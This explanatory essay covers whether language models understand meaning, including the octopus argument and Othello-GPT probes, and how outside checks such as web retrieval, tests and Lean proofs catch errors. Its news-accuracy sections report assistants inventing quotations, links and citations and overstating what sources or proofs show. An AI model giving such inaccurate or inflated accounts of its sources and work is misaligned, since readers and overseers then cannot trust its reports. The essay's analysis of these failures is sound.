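In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. Then it grows lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

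The octopus manages small talk well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for an opinion. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A may well be satisfied. The reply has about as little basis as Google's explanation of licking a badger twice. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and the bear eats A before A discovers the deception.

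Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus argument builds on two older arguments. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules in a library of books. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but nobody inside does. In 1990 Stevan Harnad named the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for. His example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese.

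Searle assumes that the room answers perfectly. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will eventually fail, which makes their argument easier to test.

### The premise about form

Bender and Koller define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, which is a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. For example, e might be "Open the window!" and i the wish to have a particular window opened. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Each expression in a language also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses and helps the listener work out the intent.

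The conclusion depends on the premise that text alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out either the intents or the conventional meanings. Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help, because people constantly think of new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

The argument's prediction about behaviour has not held up well. Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and they answer many requests that nobody has made before. But the argument doesn't rest on behaviour alone. Bender and Koller consider translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in each language, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.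 That reply is consistent, but if they treat every success that way, no performance could count against the premise. A better test is to look inside a model for information about whatever produced its training text.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word can have meaning without a link to an object. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the objects it refers to. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use stamps made of scent. These would all be stamps because they have the same role: someone pays for one and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

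On this view, called conceptual role theory, a model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "payment", "letter" and "delivery" has learned part of what the word means. The octopus lacks another part of meaning, such as what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus to people who didn't yet know that water is H₂O but already meant something by "water".

Part of this dispute is about the definition of "understanding". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that text is obviously enough if understanding means knowing how words relate to one another, but obviously not if it means being able to act in the world.

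Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, raise the more serious objection that the same pattern can fit many subjects. The rule for "and" makes "A and B" true only when both parts are true. An electrical circuit can follow the same rule with high and low voltages, and nobody thinks the circuit means "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its members happened to write the same texts as English speakers, a model would learn the same thing from either set of texts.

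The objection shows that text can't settle meanings with logical certainty. But a rule with four cases fits far more subjects than a network of many thousands of words does. The imagined community is also hard to describe in detail. If "stamp" meant a volcano, people would hardly write that they had bought ten at the post office, unless "bought", "ten" and "post office" had all changed meaning to match.

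### What models learn from bare sequences

Piantadosi and Hill consider it an empirical question whether a model can discover concepts by predicting text. Board games are a good test because researchers know exactly what produced each sequence of moves.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, without the rules or any description of the board. After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. The researchers also left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, then tested the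 model on games it had not seen. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, which it could not have achieved by memorising games.

They then trained probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe classified one square differently, then let the model continue. Its predictions changed to match the altered board. Checked against the legal moves on that board, the new predictions had 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

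A probe might succeed by using a record of past moves, even if the model hasn't worked out which discs changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this. A simple probe that classified discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent was 99% accurate, closing 92% of the gap between the accuracy possible from such a record and perfect accuracy. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found signs of the board in seven language models they trained on Othello.

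A model can represent the Othello board internally and still fail to use that representation for anything but predicting moves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained Othello models on a small sample of these labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.703, no better than a network with no earlier Othello training, which scored 0.708. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the results were often wrong but still allowed the same legal next moves as the real board. The models had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

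Jin and Rinard tested a case that Bender and Koller had discussed. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only on Java code could not learn to run such code. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could get some meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

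*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes a model trained without such equipment. The model learned from programs in a simple language whose commands move a robot around a grid, turn it, and make it pick up or put down markers. Each of the 500,000 training texts showed five starting grids with their final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The texts never showed the robot's position partway through a program. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

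Probes could also partly recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. But the model might have stored only a list of commands, leaving the probe to compute their effects. As a control, the researchers changed the meanings of the commands and trained new probes on the same activity. If the model had stored only the list, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones.

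| Type of probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did best with the real meanings, which suggests that the model itself had learned some of what the commands do. The column with all five commands changed exaggerates the effect, because four of the new commands turn the robot, which makes its direction harder to follow. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison, and the drop there is small but consistent.

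The Othello and robot experiments refute the premise in its general form by showing that a learner that sees only sequences can work out a good deal about something it never sees. But the moves in Othello completely determine the board, whereas a person's words don't completely determine what the person meant. The evidence for ordinary language is less direct. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the internal representations of a text model and an image model can line up closely after a simple linear transformation, which suggests that text carries much of the structure of the visible world.

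### Borrowed reference

Another reply to Bender and Koller accepts that words need a link to the world but denies that each speaker has to create it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

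Luke knows about Peano only from one mistaken sentence in an article. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. A model's training text consists of words that already have a history of use, so the model's lack of experience with Peano or elms doesn't stop its words from referring to them.

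Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model, as distinct from its words, refers to anything. They also leave open whether a model belongs to a language community in the way Luke does. Belonging to one may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't even borrow a word's reference from other speakers, because borrowing it requires an intention to keep it. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. A speaker's intention also determines whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a model has nothing to settle which is meant, partly because it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers in both cases.

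That is true only of the first step. Each layer of the model then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the activity for "bat" in a passage about caves differs from that in a passage about cricket. This removes one of the main reasons Hattiangadi and Schoubye give for denying that models have intentions, though it doesn't prove that they do.

Those who consider a chatbot's text meaningless still have to explain why people learn so much from it. One answer is "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader assumes that "bats" means the animals and learns something true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to Mandelkern and Linzen's position, arguing that models get around the grounding problem, rather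 than solving it, by using content that people have already connected to the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen have the better argument about words, but the question of intentions remains open. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

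### Images, tools and feedback

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, or from records of whether a conversation achieved its purpose. Most current assistants also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so the original argument no longer applies to them directly.

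In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism for this kind of link. Some components in the middle layers of the models gathered information about the surroundings and used it to predict the word for what was there. Nobody had trained the models specifically to make this connection, and it also appeared in conversations that included images.

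Human learning suggests that images may not be enough, though. Bender and Koller cite research in which Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person in the room spoke to them but not when they heard a recording. The children needed someone to interact with. Ratings and tools give a model some of this interaction. When a program the model wrote fails, the error message shows that the code didn't have the intended effect. A rater who marks down an answer for misreading the question provides evidence of what the asker meant.

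Reinforcement learning can reward a whole answer for satisfying a rater or passing a test, which is closer to having a purpose than predicting tokens is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore understate this later training when they treat it as more practice at predicting tokens. The training still doesn't check the model's next answer.

### Meaning, understanding and checking

People often confuse three claims: that a model's words mean nothing, that the model doesn't understand them, and that it doesn't check whether they say what was intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first claim, and Bender and Koller defend the second. Even if both are wrong, the third may still be true.

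Luke's sentence about Peano means something, and he understands it well enough to text it to a friend. But he hasn't checked it, and it is false. Giving a model everything Luke has would not ensure that it checked its sentences either. A sentence has to mean something before it can be false, so if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has not strictly said anything false, and only the reader's interpretation is false.

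The same is true of checking what a writer intended. Suppose someone writes "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", meaning that the boy was carrying the briefcase. The writer knows English and knows what they mean, but unless they reread the sentence or show it to someone, they may not notice that it can also mean that Frank used the briefcase as a weapon.

Software can also check something without understanding it. CourtListener's citation tool doesn't require any understanding of law to report that it has no match for an invented case.

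| Example | Do the words mean anything? | Does the source understand them? | Did it check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ants' trail | No | No | No |
| Luke's text about Peano | Yes | Yes | No |
| "No match" from a citation tool | Yes | No | Yes |
| An answer from a model without tools | Disputed | Disputed | No |

Othello-GPT shows how a model can hold relevant information without using it as a check. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that simple probes of the model's activity could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell which rule a move broke. But the model gives illegal moves some probability, which rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Its top choice is nearly always legal, but sampling from all its probabilities will sometimes produce an illegal move, which a short program that applied the rules to the board would always reject.

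No such program exists to check what a user means. A model that understood the word "phone" perfectly still couldn't tell from the word alone whether the user meant a landline. It could ask, though, and the user's reply would be evidence from outside the model. If the model then changed its answer to fit the reply, it would have checked its interpretation of the question.

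## Cited news answers and computer-checked proofs: checks from outside the model

A user's reply can show what the user meant, but checking whether an answer is true usually requires another source. Most assistants now search the web and link to what they find. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check proofs a model has written. Both methods use something independent of the model, but after a search the model still writes the answer by sampling, whereas Lean itself accepts or rejects the proof.

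### How a web page gets into an answer

When an assistant searches, software sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the pages and copies passages from them into the model's input. Developers call this retrieval. The model then writes its answer through the usual loop, but the passages change its probabilities because it has learned that answers tend to agree with the text supplied for them. If the toy model that gave Canberra a probability of 0.7 now has a government page in its input that names Canberra as the capital, that probability might rise to 0.98. If the search had instead found a joke page that names Sydney, the probability of Sydney might rise to 0.6.

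In some systems the model also writes the links, token by token, so it can attach the wrong page or invent an address. A link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence or that the page is right.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, the feature advised people to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. It also answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" as though eating rocks were normal. Google's *AI Overviews* traces the rocks answer to satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. Gizmodo names The Onion as a source of such satire. Google traced the glue advice to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums". Some of the jokes were about ten years old, according to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*.

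In both cases retrieval worked as designed. It found pages that matched the question, and the answers repeated them fairly faithfully. The person who recommended glue was joking, so the system had what Bender and Koller call the expression but not the intent.

Google said that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate" because they show only information that top search results back up. The glue advice was false but had a real source, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition, and under the one based on grounding it doesn't. A year later, the feature explained the badger saying, which had no source, so Google's claim had exceptions even by Google's own standard.

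Google responded by limiting satire and forum posts, and by not showing overviews for some kinds of question. These changes affect which pages reach the model, but none of them checks the advice against known facts about food. 9to5Google reports that a search for "how much glue to add to pizza" later produced the advice again, this time with links to news articles about Google's original mistake. Those articles described the mistake accurately and didn't recommend glue.

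### What journalists found when they followed the links

One of the largest tests of cited answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

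The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, and their journalists graded 2,709 of them. They checked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it kept opinion apart from fact, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed. On each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

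They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. The most common significant issues were sourcing problems (31% of answers), inaccuracy (20%), and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants differed greatly in sourcing, but all had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so better links evidently did not come with fewer factual errors.

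Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited a source wrongly or in a way nobody could check. For example, it attributed several claims about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of the five links it supplied went to CBC. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster may have caused this, because Gemini may have named the broadcaster without using its reporting. If so, the test exaggerates how badly Gemini handles sources when people don't make that request.

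The other assistants had the same problem to a lesser degree. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of America but referred to only three of them, and the others included a 2012 article about mumps. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced links to pages that didn't exist. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

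Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant issues with its accuracy. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations and altered a third, changing union leader Sharon Graham's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". We would expect this kind of paraphrase from a program that samples likely words, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing and nothing in the sampling loop requires quoted text to match the original.

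The errors the journalists found, together with the glue, show how a link and an answer can come apart in different ways:

| Answer | Did the linked page support it? | Was the page right? |
|---|---|---|
| Use glue to keep cheese on pizza (Google) | Yes | No, it was a joke |
| US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini) | No, they were a punishment over fentanyl trafficking | Yes |
| A bird flu vaccine trial is under way in Oxford (Copilot) | Yes | Only in 2006, when the BBC published it |
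| Francis is the current pope (ChatGPT, May 2025) | No, one link led to a Wikipedia page about Yle | Beside the point |

Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then added that he had died on 21 April 2025. The search had supplied the fact that made the first statement false, and the model had copied it into its answer, but nothing made the model compare the two statements and drop one.

### How much weight the news test can bear

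The graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants had used, and some of those organisations have a direct interest in the result. CBC/Radio-Canada, for instance, is suing OpenAI over copyright. The graders also had to use their own judgement about what counted as "significant". But a missing page or an altered quotation is easy to confirm, and the report gives many examples.

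The test's age is a bigger limitation. ChatGPT's free version then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash, both far behind the models of late 2026. Assistants were already improving when the test took place. The BBC had run a similar study six months earlier, and in the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, even though the earlier study had used paid versions of three of the assistants. That fall is too large to be chance in samples of 362 and 237 answers. Chance could explain the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%.

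The EBU appears not to have repeated the test in 2026, so it is unclear how current assistants would do on the same questions. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures, alongside a survey in which 10% of people used chatbots for news.

Better models could make fewer mistakes in reading a page, but their answers would still depend on what the page says. Medical researcher Weikuan Gu and his team asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Published papers may also contain invented references. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues found that about one in 277 biomedical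 papers from the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. A model that accurately summarises such a paper may repeat the invented reference while providing a genuine link to the paper it summarised.

Software could catch some of these errors without understanding the news. A short program could open each link to check that the page exists, then search the page for any words quoted in the answer. It would have flagged the Graham quotation, much as CourtListener's tool flags invented legal citations. No such program can tell whether a page supports a paraphrase, so someone has to read the page. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

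### Running code and testing it

Running a program gives a more reliable result than reading a page, because a processor follows its instructions whether or not the result looks plausible. An assistant that multiplies 4,817 by 2,936 with one line of code gets the right digits and only has to copy them.

Longer programs need tests, which run the code on inputs for which someone already knows the correct output. Suppose a model writes a function to identify leap years that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. Tests for 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2026 all pass. The function is still wrong about 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. A test for 2100 would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of including it. If the same model writes both the function and the tests, a gap in what it has learned can affect both.

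A proof can cover every input at once. Slides for a March 2026 talk by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, titled *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, in Lean's language. The AI's version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct "for every possible input". Slides for a May talk, also titled *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), give the theorem, which shows that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 GiB (1,024³ bytes), at any compression level, gives back the original.

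The size limit means that "every possible input" was slightly too broad. The equation also doesn't require compressed files to be smaller, which matters to users of a compression program. Two programs that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. To find out whether files get smaller, someone still has to compress a few and compare their sizes.

### How Lean checks a proof

No mathematician can check every result they rely on. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and presents Lean, which dates from 2013, as a way to relieve it. A person or a model writes a proof as code, and Lean checks it down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026).

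A small program called the kernel does the checking. It starts from a few axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, and from the definitions in the code. A simple case is 2 + 2 = 4. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

Applying them one at a time gives

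2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Each step follows from a rule, so the kernel accepts the proof. Nobody can get it to accept 2 + 2 = 5 this way, because the same rules always lead to 4. Adding ten persuasive pages in favour of 5 would make no difference, since the kernel processes only the formal code.

A language model that judges proofs is very different from a proof checker's kernel, whose result depends only on the steps of the proof. In Madiraju's experiment, one small model accepted nearly all the defective solutions.

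*Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, describes Lean as a small trusted kernel that checks proofs from untrusted sources. This design suits models that are often wrong. If a model writes a thousand faulty proofs and one sound one, the kernel will pick out the sound one. Unlike a web search by itself, the kernel determines which of the model's outputs are accepted.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

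On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements.

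None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is weak evidence that Lean would have caught their error. More than half the papers had no code, and all three were withdrawn because of the same mistake, so the odds were slightly better than even that it would turn up among papers without code anyway. The way Lean's kernel works is better evidence. No rule lets a proof replace x with −x without justification, so a formal version of the argument would have failed at that line.

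Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not prove the paper's main result. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 for which the code doesn't even state that result. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the paper and never claimed that it proved more than that. But someone who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

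### When the formal statement means something else

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended, which specialists call faithfulness. Subtraction, for example, can make a statement unfaithful. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, and none are negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a bank's software never lets customers withdraw more than they have, and states the theorem as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0" using natural numbers. Lean accepts a one-line proof, because every natural number is at least 0. But the theorem holds even when a customer with £2 withdraws £3, because Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. The software records a balance of £0 and the bank loses £1, though the proof is valid. With integers, 2 − 3 would be −1, so the theorem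 would need the extra condition that the withdrawal is no larger than the balance.

Some mistakes make a statement too hard to prove. Xena gives a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number that is 3 or more. The careless version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

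| Formal statement about natural numbers | In ordinary arithmetic | In Lean | Would a failed proof reveal the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3 = 0 | False | Provable | No |
| a − b ≥ 0 for all a and b | False | Provable | No |
| a − b + b = a for all a and b | True | False, since 2 − 3 + 3 = 3 | Yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem with 0 allowed | False | False | Yes |

An error in a Lean statement is more dangerous when it makes the statement too easy, because the proof then succeeds and nobody has a reason to check the statement again. If the error makes the statement false, someone will try to prove it, fail and look for the reason.

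A Lean user would quickly spot the Fermat mistake because the statement is only two lines long. Stating modern results can take far more code. The company Axiom recently used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The file with its statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, about 5,600 of which hold the definitions that matter. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

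The article concludes that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable because most wrong definitions would make such a precise list false, and so impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't protect against a mistake like the bank's, which makes the theorem easier to prove.

Such problems help explain why seven Lean experts responded cautiously to OpenAI's release. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the use of AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think doing so would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources. A faulty definition in a shared library affects every later theorem that uses it.

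### Written proofs and checked proofs

A formal statement can be right even if the formal proof has little to do with the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this point in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* about OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof.

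They separate two tasks. In the first, people have already translated the theorem faithfully into Lean, and the AI only has to find a formal proof that Lean accepts. In the second, the AI must translate a whole text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. Success at the first, easier task shows that the theorem is true but not that the written argument is sound, because the AI may have found a different proof or fixed a gap without saying so.

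They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no computer can solve. This rules out a perfect general translator, but mathematicians can still settle the meaning of a single statement by reading it. For someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, a faithful statement and an accepted proof are enough. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its methods.

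A result from December 2026 shows how far the two can diverge. OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly, without creases or sudden changes of direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares OpenAI's six papers with the Lean code:

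| | The papers | The Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whole families of exceptions, infinitely many in all | At least one exception exists |
| Method | Khovanov homology (lead paper) | A count of objects called nonabelian monopoles |

One exception is enough to disprove the conjecture, so the Lean proof settles whether it is true. OpenAI states that the code doesn't cover the further claim that there are infinitely many exceptions. Mathematicians will have to check that claim by reading the papers.

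The same gap appears in much more modest claims. After reading the Xena article, the website Artificial Wasteland reviewed the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six different kernels accepted every file, but that 13 statements in the pages' prose, which no kernel could check, claimed more than the files proved.

### Checking the checker

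Someone who wants to rely on a Lean proof also has to compile its code, which is usually easy. But Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the company asked Xena's author to examine, ran to 13 million lines. An ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the author could not confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

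The axioms also need checking, because anyone can add one that assumes the conclusion. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. A tool called Comparator catches both. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a person supplies the statement and a list of permitted axioms, and Comparator checks whether the solution proves that statement using only those axioms. This also prevents a model from replacing the theorem with an easier one. Comparator can't check whether the person's statement accurately expresses the intended claim.

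The kernel can have bugs too. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug, one that could let the kernel accept a false proof. Comparator can check a proof with a second, separately written kernel, which might not have the same bug. Separately written kernels have much less in common than two language models trained on similar text.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that believing a result because Lean has checked it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman believes such results but wouldn't claim to know they are true without studying them. That is fair, and it applies to most things people learn from experts. But some authorities' mistakes are easier for others to catch. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean proof and get the same result. When a lawyer asked ChatGPT about the invented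 *Varghese* decision, it said the case was on Westlaw but gave the lawyer nothing to rerun.

### Which questions have a checker

Lean can check an answer only after someone has stated the question formally, so it is useful for little beyond mathematics and some software. Answers to other questions can be checked only by weaker methods or not at all.

| Question | Check outside the model | What the check leaves open |
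|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | A proof in Lean | Whether the formal statement is faithful |
| Does this function work? | Tests | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Does this court decision exist? | Court records | Whether it supports the argument |
| Who is the Pope? | A current news page | Whether anything has changed since |
| How many people died in a recent earthquake? | Official counts | Deaths not yet counted, and counts that disagree |
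| Did the user mean a landline? | The user's reply | Very little |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | Nothing that settles it | How to define the word and weigh the evidence |

The EBU's results roughly follow this pattern. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 40% for the question about Orbán and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The rate was 47% for the question about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. That question has a correct answer, but the reported number kept changing, and assistants tended to combine articles from different dates.

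When no check can settle a question, such as whether Orbán is a dictator, an assistant can still report who has called him one, when, and on what grounds. Readers can compare each of those statements with the original. EBU graders objected when assistants didn't say whose opinion they were reporting. Copilot, for example, stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, but its source was an interview in which a Czech politician, Alexandr Vondra, gave that as an opinion. If Copilot had attributed the claim to Vondra, readers could have confirmed in the linked interview that he said it.

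## What readers infer from the form of an answer, and how often they are right

Most questions have no checker like Lean, and most people don't open the links an assistant gives them. They judge an answer by what they already know and by its form: how well it reads, how long and detailed it is, how sure it sounds, and whether it includes links or reasoning. Experiments suggest that people who don't know the subject do only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones this way.

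### Fluent answers and long ones

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one in the same style. For example, both plant answers ended with "Easy care for a stylish plant," but the correct advice was to let the soil dry out between waterings and avoid direct sun, while the wrong advice was to water every day and keep the plant in direct sun.

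People rated answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings follow a bell curve, someone who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than someone who saw a wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In one part of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people judged 40 answers each. They read the question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the measure Phalod used for self-checking, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities.

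In the other part, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and a level of certainty. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words. People had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

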